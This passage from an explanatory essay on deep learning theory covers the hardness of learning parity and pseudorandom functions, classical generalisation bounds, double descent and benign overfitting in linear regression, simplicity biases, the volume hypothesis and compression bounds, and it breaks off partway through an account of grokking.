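The theorem is a strong result about what gradient updates can compute. It means that nobody can prove a general failure of deep learning on parity without restricting the starting weights, the batches or the noise. But it gives little support to the claim that large networks learn almost anything, because the starting weights already contain the learning method, and gradient descent only writes to memory. Random weights would almost never contain such a method. Abbe and Sandon say there may be no practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with this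 construction, and they believe that networks with random starting weights can't learn parity in polynomial time. Abbe and colleagues exclude networks constructed this way from their conjecture about leaps.

A pretrained language model doesn't start from random weights either, so theorems that assume random initial weights can't establish what it can learn from further training. The construction doesn't show whether pretraining produces anything like a general learning algorithm, which is an empirical question.

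### Rules that no efficient method can learn

Even a specially built network can learn only what some efficient algorithm can learn. That excludes the pseudorandom functions of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, each of which is easy to compute only with its secret key, for example 128 random bits.

A network that learned to predict a pseudorandom function without the key could be used to tell the function's outputs from coin tosses efficiently, which is supposed to be impossible. The test would be to train the network on part of a table of outputs and check its predictions on the rest. On real coin tosses it would be right about half the time, so a noticeably better result would show that the table came from the function. If the function is secure, then no feasible training method can produce a network that predicts it, whatever the architecture, size or starting weights. A few hundred outputs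 would usually be enough to identify the key in principle, but there are 2¹²⁸ keys to try, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

Unlike the variance bound, this limit depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist, but it applies to every efficient method, not only gradient descent. Parity comes close to this category if some of its labels are wrong, because wrong labels give wrong equations, which make Gaussian elimination fail. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe any algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as d to a power proportional to k, even with very little noise. They also report that several cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption.

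Critics sometimes cite a more familiar result, that training a neural network is NP-hard. This means no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best weights for every data set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Blum and Rivest proved this in 1988 for a network with only three units.

NP-hardness is weaker evidence about practice, because a problem can be NP-hard even if almost all the cases that people meet are easy. The hard data sets in such proofs are usually artificial, and the proof for three units assumes a fixed network size, whereas an engineer can use a bigger network. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that fitting the training data takes only polynomial time in very wide networks. Simon and colleagues describe a wider shift in the theory of deep learning towards predicting average behaviour instead of proving worst-case bounds. The parity results are more relevant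 to average behaviour, since they concern a randomly chosen target and random inputs.

### What "almost any" can mean

Networks with enough surplus parameters can fit almost any finite table of labels, but parity alone makes it doubtful that they can learn almost any rule that a small network can represent. Of the 2³⁰ parities on 30 bits, only about 1 in 34,000 depend on four bits or fewer, the range in which Barak and colleagues saw training succeed. More training steps would extend that range, but each additional relevant bit greatly increases the number of steps needed.

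The remaining possibility is that "almost any" refers to the tasks people actually give to networks. Abbe and Sandon offer a plausible reason why networks succeed on these tasks. The objects in a photograph are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network probably already computes something slightly correlated with that pixel, so the gradient is informative from the start. On this account, large networks can learn a wide range of targets because those targets have simple features that partly predict the answer, not because parameter space has many directions.

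However, researchers would have to check this for each kind of task. Barak and colleagues do not settle to what extent practical tasks, including language processing and writing programs, contain subproblems that resemble parity.

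## Why fitting the data does not by itself give correct predictions on new data

Abbe and Sandon's network fitted 1,000 parity labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. Image classifiers that also fit their training data perfectly usually do much better on new photographs. An older statistical theory describes when good results on training data carry over to new data, but it gives no useful guarantee in either case.

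### The classical guarantee

A classifier's true error is the chance that it mislabels a new example from the same source as the training data. Its training error is the share of training examples it mislabels, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two. If someone chooses a classifier before seeing the data, the gap is usually small, just as a poll of a random sample usually comes close to the opinion of the whole population. This reasoning doesn't hold for a trained classifier, because training uses the data to pick whichever candidate does best on them, and among enough candidates, some will do well by luck.

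The classical solution is a bound that holds for every candidate at once, a property called uniform convergence. The bound then also holds for the candidate that training picks. For M candidates and n examples, a standard inequality gives

gap ≤ √[ (ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ]

for all of them together, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 4.3 percentage points for a single candidate and 7.3 for a thousand.

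Most classes of models have infinitely many members, so theorists replace ln M with a measure of capacity. The usual one is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling. Cover's formula gives a VC dimension of D for a linear threshold unit with D features. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class has uniform convergence exactly when its capacity is finite, and the bound gets tighter as capacity falls. Capacity often grows with the number of parameters, but a class with only one parameter can have infinite capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the sine curves sin(αx).

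The practical advice was to keep the class of models small. But a class can be too small to contain any good classifier, so error on new data should fall and then rise as capacity grows, in a U-shaped curve. The alternative was regularisation, which accepts some training errors in exchange for lower capacity. Either way, a perfect fit to noisy data was a warning sign. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes a textbook that says such fits are "unlikely to predict future data well at all".

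### Why the guarantee is empty for large networks

If a computer stores each of the sevens-and-ones network's 78,601 parameters in 16 bits, the network has 2^1,257,616 possible settings. With 1,000 images, the formula gives an upper limit on the gap of about 2,100 percentage points, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100. It would take about 44 million images to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points.

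A better measure of capacity might improve these figures, but the random-label experiment limits how much. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network had a gap between training and test accuracy of 90 points on random labels and 14 points on true ones. A bound that depends only on the class of models and the number of examples is the same in both cases, so it must allow for a gap of about 90 points, which makes it useless for the true labels.

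Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that ordinary training fitted the random labels, so the set of functions that training can reach can't be small. The experiment therefore also rules out the idea that a network's effective capacity is low because training reaches only a small part of what the network can represent.

They also describe a problem that doesn't depend on capacity. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong at random, in new data as well as in the training data. Even the best possible classifier has a true error of 10%. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero, so the gap between its training error and its true error is at least 10 percentage points, however much data it has. Classical theory aims for a bound on this gap that shrinks towards zero as the data grow, but no valid bound can do so for such a network.

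The classical theorems are still correct. Their guarantees hold for every possible source of data, and a network without such a guarantee may do well on a particular source. When the data are noisy, an error bound can be informative without shrinking to zero, if it comes close to the noise level. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) derives such bounds for linear regression by considering only perfect fits with small weights. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, the error of all these fits approaches the noise level. So uniform convergence can be useful, but only after something other than capacity has narrowed down the perfect fits.

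### Four rules that fit the same six examples

A small case shows why something has to single them out. Suppose a target assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible three-bit inputs, which allows 256 targets. In the training data, 000, 001, 010 and 100 have the label 0, and 011 and 101 have the label 1. Four targets fit these six examples, one for each way of labelling the remaining two inputs:

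| Label of 110 | Label of 111 | A rule that gives these labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The third bit is 1, and so is exactly one of the others |
| 0 | 1 | The third bit is 1, and so is at least one of the others |
| 1 | 0 | Exactly two bits are 1 |
| 1 | 1 | At least two bits are 1 |

On each unseen input, two of the rules give 0 and two give 1. Any method that predicts the two missing labels therefore gets one right on average over the four rules. For example, a method that predicts 1 for both gets 0, 1, 1 and 2 right across the four rules. More generally, the no-free-lunch theorems show that no method does better than any other on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible targets, so a method that beats guessing on some targets must do worse than guessing on others.

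Restricting the class of models can help, but capacity doesn't determine which restriction to choose. For instance, a linear threshold unit must label 111 as 1. Its scores for 011 and 101 have the same sum as its scores for 001 and 111, because both pairs contain the same bits. The first two scores are positive and the score for 001 is not, so the score for 111 must be positive. This restriction leaves the second and fourth rules.

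If we reverse the answer on 111 in every labelling that a threshold unit can produce, the resulting class has exactly the same capacity but leaves the first and third rules instead. The two classes have the same guarantee but give opposite answers for 111. Choosing between them requires an assumption about the target, called an inductive bias.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply that the theorems may matter little in practice, because real data are very different from a target drawn at random. They measure the difference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign yes-or-no labels to 1,000 images but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 900 bits, so programs that short can produce fewer than one in 10³⁰ of the labellings. They argue that the problems people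 care about share much structure and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit these problems well.

This is a good reason not to treat the average over all targets as a forecast. But it explains generalisation by a match between the network's bias and the data, and a large number of parameters doesn't guarantee that match. (Whether the bias amounts to a preference for simple functions is a further question.)

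### When the error falls a second time

The U-shaped curve also turned out to be incomplete. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured error on new data for models of increasing capacity, including neural networks and decision trees. The error fell and then rose, as expected, and peaked near the point where the model could just fit all the training data. In simple models, this is where the number of parameters roughly equals the number of examples. Beyond the peak the error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum, a pattern they called double descent. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, reports that Nakkiran and colleagues later found double descent with more training passes as well as with larger models.

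In linear models, the peak occurs because a model with just enough parameters to fit its data has only one perfect fit, which sometimes requires very large weights. Suppose there is one training example, and its label contains a random error of 1. If the model has one feature, with a value of 0.1, its weight must change by 10 to fit the error. If the model has 100 features with values of about 1, changing the weight vector by a length of about 0.1 is enough. The extra parameters allow the same correction to be spread over many small weight changes.

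Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the whole curve for linear regression. In the simplest version, each label is a weighted sum of p features plus noise. The features are independent and equally variable. The squared length of the true weights is r², and the noise has variance σ². Above the threshold, the model uses the minimum-norm fit, meaning the perfect fit closest to zero, which gradient descent also found in the three-weight example. For large n and p, the squared error on new inputs (not counting the noise in their own labels) is

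σ² · p/(n − p) if p is less than n

r² · (1 − n/p) + σ² · n/(p − n) if p is greater than n

With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, this gives:

| Parameters per example | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 |
| 1.1 | 10.5 |
| 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

After the peak, the error falls and then rises towards 5, the error of a model that always predicts zero. The smallest model in the table does best. So double descent by itself doesn't show that larger models generalise better, since the second fall may only be a recovery from the peak. This example favours small models because, by design, the features contain the whole signal however few there are. Hastie and colleagues show that when additional features supply missing information, the lowest error can occur beyond the peak.

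The peak is partly a result of requiring a perfect fit. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, and a strong enough penalty shrinks all predictions to zero, so with the best penalty its error never exceeds 5 in this example. Hastie and colleagues prove that in this model, ridge regression with the best penalty has lower error than the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of parameters to examples.

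The peak can also be hard to see in practice, because finding it can require testing many closely spaced model sizes under particular experimental conditions (*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, 2019). In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that for several of the methods Belkin and colleagues studied, the curve returns to a U shape if one counts effective parameters instead of all parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this analysis doesn't cover deep learning. The phenomenon also wasn't new in 2018, since *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces related findings back to 1989.

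### Ten parameters per example

The same linear model can show the effect of dimension without noise. Suppose there are 1,000 noiseless examples and 10,000 equally variable features. The minimum-norm fit has zero training error, but it recovers only the part of the true weights that lies within the 1,000 directions the examples span, and sets the rest to zero. Because all directions are alike, this part contains on average a tenth of the squared length of the true weights.

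The fit therefore recovers a tenth of the signal, and its error on new inputs is 90% of the error from always predicting zero. It would recover only a hundredth of the signal with 100,000 features, and all of it with 1,000 or fewer. In this model, extra parameters guarantee a perfect fit but make predictions on new inputs worse.

Now keep the 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, but let the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Ten strong directions have a variance of 1,000 each, and the 9,990 weak ones have a variance of 1. The formulas of Hastie and colleagues give these errors:

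| Input directions | Where the signal lies | Share of the signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| All equally strong | Anywhere | 90% |
| 10 strong, 9,990 weak | In the strong directions | 0.01% |
| 10 strong, 9,990 weak | In the weak directions | 91% |

All three fits have the same number of parameters, the same number of examples and zero training error. Their results differ because a small weight on a strong direction is enough to change the output a lot, so the minimum-norm fit attributes as much as it can to the strong directions. This inductive bias is excellent for a target that depends on those directions and nearly useless for one that doesn't.

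### Hiding noise in weak directions

The weak directions are useful when labels contain noise, though they seem unhelpful here. Each example's component in the 9,990 weak directions has a length of about 100, and the components of different examples are nearly at right angles. To fit an error of 1 in one label, the model can add a weight vector of length 1/100 along that example's component. This changes the prediction for a typical new input by only about 0.01. A thousand such changes, with random signs, add up to about 0.32. The square of this is about 0.1, so about a tenth of the noise variance reaches the predictions, even though the model has fitted all the noise.

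Bartlett and colleagues call this benign overfitting, and they worked out when it happens in linear regression. List the variances of the inputs along their main directions from largest to smallest as λ₁, λ₂ and so on. (These are the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix.) Two effective ranks measure how many directions remain, in effect, after setting aside the k strongest:

rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

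Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

Both ranks equal the number of remaining directions if the remaining variances are all equal, and are smaller otherwise. For variances of 4, 1, 1 and 1, r₀ is 1.75 and R₀ is about 2.6, but r₁ and R₁ are both 3.

Let k\* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a certain constant times n. This is the number of directions that count as strong. Overfitting is benign if three ratios approach zero as n grows:

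- r₀/n compares the total variance with that of the strongest direction. If it is large, the weak directions together drown out the signal.
- k\*/n measures the noise that gets into the strong directions. Estimating k\* weights from n noisy labels has this cost in ordinary regression too.
- n/R, with R calculated after removing the k\* strong directions, measures the noise that gets through the weak ones. It is small if there are far more of them than examples and their variances are similar enough.

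The last two ratios must be small, because if k\* is not small compared with n, or there are too few weak directions, the expected error from noise is at least a fixed fraction of the noise variance. The first condition is also nearly necessary, since Bartlett and colleagues show that predictions are poor for some targets when r₀/n is large.

In the example with ten strong directions, the three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.1. The last two predict that roughly 11% of the noise variance gets through, and the formulas of Hastie and colleagues give 12%. One can then add more weak directions while keeping the ten strong ones, the signal and the 1,000 examples as they are:

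| Features | r₀/n | Share of the signal lost | Share of the noise variance that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.01% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 0.11 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 25% | 0.3% |

If the noise has the same variance as the signal, increasing the dimension first reduces the total error from 12% of the signal's variance to about 2.7%, then raises it to about 26%. The error rises once the weak directions start to absorb the signal as well as the noise.

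This is the best support that linear theory gives to the geometric explanation. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a perfect fit to noisy labels always reduces accuracy unless there are many more unimportant directions than examples, so a surplus of parameters is essential. But even an infinite dimension isn't sufficient. If the variances fall as 1/k², then rₖ is roughly k, so k\* is proportional to n and the second ratio never becomes small. If they fall as 1/k, their sum is infinite, and the theory doesn't apply. Among sequences of the form 1/(k^α (log k)^β), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 work.

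The conditions are less restrictive when the dimension is large but finite. The variances of the original inputs can even fall exponentially across directions, provided that a little independent variation is added in every direction. Overfitting is then benign if the number of directions grows faster than the number of examples, n, and the total added variance stays small compared with n, but not exponentially small in n.

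### Harmless overfitting and useful predictions

"Benign" means that fitting the noise does little harm, not that the model predicts well. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) compares the error of the perfect fit with that of the best-tuned ridge regression. Its condition for the two errors to be close doesn't involve the target, so a perfect fit can be nearly as good as a tuned one even when both predict poorly.

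Accuracy on new data depends on which directions carry the target's signal. In *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, Tsigler and Bartlett (2020) derive a lower bound on the signal lost that treats each direction separately. The fit recovers the signal in a direction well only if the variance in that direction is large compared with the total variance of the weak directions divided by n. In the example with 10,000 features, this threshold is about 10. The strong directions have variance 1,000, far above the threshold, and the weak ones have variance 1, well below it.

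A target could plausibly lie in the strong directions if a few hidden quantities determine both the label and the features. Hastie and colleagues study this case, with each feature a noisy measurement of the hidden quantities. In a picture of a digit, for example, the slant of the writing and the thickness of the pen affect hundreds of pixels at once. Directions that reflect these hidden quantities become stronger as the number of features grows, because every feature adds evidence about them while the measurement noise averages out.

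In simulations with 20 hidden quantities and 400 examples, the error kept falling as features were added beyond the threshold. With many features, the best ridge penalty was zero, so the minimum-norm fit was as good as any ridge regression. Engineers see similar behavior in neural networks. The extra parameters improve the predictions here because each new feature carries information about the target, unlike the weak directions added in the earlier example.

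### How far the linear results apply to networks

The same reasoning partly applies to very wide networks in the kernel regime. If the true labels on the sevens and ones are replaced with coin tosses, the only thing that changes for such a network is how the labels line up with the strong directions. True labels can line up with a few of these directions, but coin-toss labels don't favour any, so the network has to fit them as noise.

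Bartlett and colleagues note that a wide network has a large but finite number of features, whose variances can fall slowly, as benign overfitting requires. However, their theorem assumes that the inputs are built from independent components, which isn't true of a network's features. They call extending the theorem to deep networks an important open problem. For classification, *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) suggests that a similar structure in the data is necessary, but this result is also for linear models.

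According to Simon and colleagues, theories of linearised networks can predict error on new data quite accurately from the structure of the inputs and the target. These theories also reproduce double descent. But they leave out feature learning, which can strengthen the directions that matter for the target, so the variances that determine whether a linear fit succeeds are no longer fixed in advance. Hastie and colleagues acknowledge that feature learning could significantly change how a perfect fit behaves on new data.

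## Whether a preference for simple functions explains generalisation

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero reaches the fit with the smallest weights, and theorists can calculate when that fit predicts well. They have no equally complete account of networks whose features change during training. According to most proposals, such networks tend to learn simple functions out of the many that fit the data. This preference could come from the architecture, if simple functions occupy more of the parameter space, or from gradient descent, if training tends to move towards them.

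### Functions that occupy more of the parameter space

The two-parameter network that computes a·b·x already has such a preference. If we draw a and b at random between −1 and 1, their product is within 0.01 of 0 about 5.6% of the time, but within 0.01 of ½ only 0.7% of the time. A product near 0 is more likely because only one of the parameters has to be small. Before training, the network is therefore about eight times as likely to compute a nearly flat line as one with a slope close to ½.

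The probability P(f) that random parameters produce the function f is the network's prior. In 2019, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied it for ReLU networks that compute yes-or-no functions of a few bits. They found that it falls roughly exponentially as functions get more complex:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) estimates the length of the shortest program that computes f, and a and b don't depend on f. If training finds functions roughly in proportion to the space they occupy, it will usually find a simple one among those that fit.

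Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether this preference matters by changing its strength in a fixed architecture. Their network had ten layers of 40 units and took seven bits as input. The input has 128 possible values, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and estimated how far the string could be compressed.

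The units used tanh, an S-shaped activation function. If the random starting weights in such a network have a larger spread, the network enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, and its preference for simple functions weakens. Mingard and colleagues trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and picking one of them at random does no better than guessing on the test inputs.

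The network predicted simple targets much better when its starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 than when they had a standard deviation of 8. Both versions did badly on very complex targets. They had the same number of parameters, the same data and the same training method, so the parameter dimension can't explain the difference on simple targets.

Even the network with the larger spread was about 10²⁵ times as likely to compute one of the simplest functions as an average one. That strong preference wasn't enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. If each extra bit of complexity halves P(f), the two effects cancel out, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. If each extra bit divides P(f) by only √2, functions of 100 bits are together about a trillion times as likely as functions of 20 bits.

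Mingard and colleagues then predicted the outcome of training without using gradient descent. They multiplied the prior by the chance that a function fits m random training examples, which is (1 − ε)ᵐ if the function is wrong on a share ε of all inputs. Their prediction closely matched the complexity of the functions that stochastic gradient descent found. In this small system, the optimiser therefore seems to add little to the preference that the architecture and starting weights already provide.

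The evidence for larger problems is less direct, because the networks were too big for the full calculation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a wider spread of starting weights also made predictions worse. Mingard and colleagues don't claim that the prior explains everything. They expect feature learning to matter on large data sets, and they think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from preferences that the optimiser adds.

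### What gradient descent prefers

When many solutions fit the data, gradient descent tends towards particular ones. In 2018, Daniel Soudry and colleagues studied linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the classifier assigns higher probability to the correct classes. They proved that if a linear boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples.

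This happens because the weights keep growing after every answer is correct, and an example's pull on them shrinks exponentially with its score. An example with a score of 10 in favour of the correct answer pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with a score of 20. The examples nearest the boundary therefore eventually determine its position.

Networks also tend to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias. In the kernel regime, this happens because patterns with larger eigenvalues are learned faster, and slowly varying patterns tend to have larger eigenvalues. One example is a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no offsets, where only the hidden weights are trained and the inputs are spread evenly around a circle. For this network, a wave with two cycles per turn has an eigenvalue about 54 times as large as that of a wave with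 ten cycles, so the ten-cycle wave takes about 54 times as long to fit.

If training stops early, the network has learned mostly the slowly varying patterns in the labels. If training continues to a perfect fit, the network must fit every pattern, but its output still has little rapid variation between the training points. Spectral bias is also consistent with findings that real networks learn simple patterns before noise and struggle with parity, which changes whenever any single relevant bit changes.

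### Random guessing as a test

Removing the optimiser is one way to separate the architecture's contribution from the optimiser's. In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues did this with a procedure called guess and check, drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. Many of these networks also did well on new data. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, under which the fits that generalise well occupy more of the parameter space than the fits that generalise badly.

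Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, got the same result with a different loss function. The result disappeared when they replaced the network with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. They concluded that it depends on how the weights determine the function, not on the loss. Bad fits exist in the original network too, but randomly drawn weights rarely produce them.

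Guess and check works only for tiny data sets. If a random network had an even chance of getting each label right, fitting 32 yes-or-no labels would take about four billion guesses. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples and two classes. They found that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent generalised better than random networks that fit the training data. They attribute Chiang and colleagues' more favourable result for guess and check to the choice of starting weights and the way the loss was normalised.

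Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied larger training sets by restricting every weight to 1 or −1 and using a method from physics to estimate how many weight settings have a given training and test accuracy. The method takes a random walk through the settings that becomes less likely to revisit combinations of accuracies it has already visited often, so it also reaches very rare ones, such as perfect fits. Some runs took more than three weeks.

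The table shows the test accuracy of their basic network, which has 75,958 weights, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar data set with pictures of clothes. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Training images | Digits: typical random fit | Digits: gradient descent | Clothes: typical random fit | Clothes: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
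| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Random fits did far better than guessing, which supports the volume hypothesis, but gradient descent did even better. Its advantage over random fits shrank as the training sets grew, from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothes. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

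That conclusion depends on how one measures the advantage. On digits, the typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothes, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4 for the same increase in data. So these figures don't show that the optimiser's contribution would become unimportant with much more data. The networks are also small, and their weights can take only two values.

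The advantage of stochastic gradient descent doesn't seem to come from its randomness. Pakman and colleagues compared computing gradients from small batches with computing them from the whole training set in 18 cases. Using the whole set gave higher average accuracy in 16, although many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs.

Evidence for the volume hypothesis doesn't consistently get stronger as networks get larger. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified setting that guess and check generalises worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, doubling the width of the hidden layer usually improved random fits slightly. Widening and deepening a network both add parameters, so the number of parameters alone can't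 determine whether good fits take up most of the volume.

Volume alone doesn't fully explain generalisation either. Whether a fit generalises depends on the labels of inputs the network hasn't seen, so saying that good fits occupy more space partly restates what needs explaining. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat large volume as a consequence of a preference for simple functions, which one can measure before choosing a target.

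### Measuring volume with singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the idea of volume precise. It considers all parameter settings near a solution whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number, and c is a constant. A smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so good settings are easier to hit at high precision. For an isolated, bowl-shaped minimum with p parameters, λ is p/2. The coefficient is smaller if some combinations of parameters can change without affecting the output.

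In the a·b network, the settings that give a slope of ½ form a smooth curve, with λ = ½ and m = 1, while those that give a slope of 0 form two crossing lines, with λ = ½ and m = 2. Because of the additional logarithm, slope 0 gains a larger advantage as the tolerance gets tighter. It is eight times as likely as slope ½ at a tolerance of 0.01, and about fifteen times as likely at 0.0001.

The theory's main results concern Bayesian learning, which weights every setting by how well it fits the data. Among regions that fit n examples equally well, a region's total weight is roughly proportional to n^(−λ). With 1,000 examples, reducing λ by 10 multiplies the weight by 10³⁰. Adding parameters has little effect on this comparison if λ stays the same, so a network with a very large p can behave like a much smaller model.

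However, gradient descent doesn't sample settings in proportion to their Bayesian weight, and the results hold only for large n. The learning coefficient is also hard to calculate for a large network. Singular learning theory gives a precise form of the volume hypothesis, but researchers still have to show that ordinary training follows it.

### A guarantee for short descriptions

A preference for short descriptions can also provide a guarantee about new data. Before looking at the training examples, assign each possible classifier h a probability P(h), with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all n examples satisfies

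true error ≤ [ ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ] / n

To prove this, consider a classifier h with true error ε. It fits n independent examples with probability at most e^(−nε). If ε is above the limit in the formula, this probability is less than δ·P(h). Summing over all such classifiers shows that the probability that any of them fits the data is at most δ.

If a fixed code describes h in B bits, P(h) can be 2^(−B), as long as no description is the beginning of another. Suppose the sevens-and-ones network fits its 1,000 images and the resulting classifier can be compressed to 100 bits. With δ = 0.05, its true error is at most 7.2%. Without compression, the bound is far above 100%, like the classical one. The guarantee depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, not on how many parameters it has.

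The same bound can distinguish true labels from random ones. Short programs can produce only a tiny share of all possible labellings, so a network that fits random labels almost certainly has a long description, which weakens the guarantee.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single classifiers to distributions over classifiers. One version replaces P(h) with the probability that random parameters fit all the training labels. If about one random network in a billion fits 1,000 labels, the typical error of the fits should be at most about 2%, ignoring small terms. So for a given number of labels, the fewer guesses guess and check needs, the better its fits should generalise.

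To get useful bounds for real networks, researchers have to find short descriptions of them. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative bounds for image classifiers by training them in a small random subspace, as in the intrinsic dimension experiments, and compressing the result. They later applied a related method to a language model the size of GPT-2, training low-rank changes within a random subspace. The resulting bound guaranteed better next-token prediction than random guessing, though the guarantee was much weaker than the model's measured performance.

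### Flexible models with a soft preference

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of those bounds, argued in a 2025 position paper that such results make deep learning much less mysterious than people suppose. He distinguishes restrictions, which exclude functions from a model, from soft inductive biases, which only make some functions preferable to others. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that he considers a flexible model, a loss that requires it to fit the data and a preference for simple solutions enough to reproduce benign interpolation (a perfect fit that still predicts well).

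For example, if training penalises the higher powers of a polynomial with a thousand coefficients much more than the lower ones, the polynomial will stay close to a line when ten data points lie on a line, but can still bend when they don't. A linear model would give similar predictions in the first case but fail in the second. The extra coefficients do little harm here because the penalty discourages their use.

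Other kinds of model also behave this way. In 2020, Wilson and Pavel Izmailov reproduced the random-label experiment with Gaussian processes, an older type of model that is strongly biased towards smooth functions but can still fit noise. This result is a good reason to reject the idea that flexibility alone must lead to poor predictions, but it does not explain why the functions a model is biased towards are the ones that predict well.

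Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a different way to measure the complexity of a trained network. Their measure counts how many directions the training examples' features actually occupy in each layer. Leaving out constants, logarithms and some technical terms, their bound is

generalisation gap ≲ √[ (1/n) · Σ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁) · rₗ ]

The sum is over layers, dₗ is the number of units in layer l, and rₗ is the effective number of directions in that layer's input. In the widest network trained on digits, the inputs to the last six layers each had 4,096 coordinates but occupied only 12 to 22 effective directions.

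When Li and Xu widened seven of that network's nine hidden layers from 64 to 4,096 units, the number of parameters rose from 6 million to 115 million, but the complexity measure fell from 64 million to 48 million. In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, increasing the depth from 20 to 110 layers reduced the measure from 8.8 million to 2.6 million. The measure also fell during training, after an early phase, so gradient descent appears to favour solutions that are simple by this measure.

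These results show that a network can have more parameters and yet lower complexity, but they don't yet explain its accuracy on new data. On digits, the generalisation gap was about two percentage points for both the narrowest and the widest network, even though the complexity fell by a quarter. On CIFAR-10, the gap did shrink, from 7.5 to 5.8 points. Also, a complexity of 48 million with 60,000 training images gives a bound of about 2,800 percentage points before constants, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100 points.

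The main theorem uses features of the whole data source, which nobody can observe. Calculating the measure from training examples alone requires an additional condition on those features, and Li and Xu leave open when networks satisfy it.

### Training as a search for compact programs

A more ambitious hypothesis is that deep learning searches for compact programs that explain the data. It has become common among researchers who study the internal workings of trained networks. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s described an ideal learner that considers every program consistent with its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry out that procedure exactly, but under this hypothesis gradient descent does something similar by building solutions from simple, reusable steps.

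The standard example is grokking, the delay between memorising training problems and solving new ones. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022, and Song and Ye observed it in larger transformers. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside a small transformer that learns to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it solved the others long after memorising those.

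The network had learned to represent numbers as angles. The method is easiest to follow on a clock face, where each hour is 30 degrees. To add 8 and 7, it turns them into 240 and 210 degrees, which add up to 450 degrees, or 90 degrees after a full turn. That is 3 o'clock, the right answer modulo 12. The transformer combines the sines and cosines of its inputs to do the equivalent modulo 113. It then gives each possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

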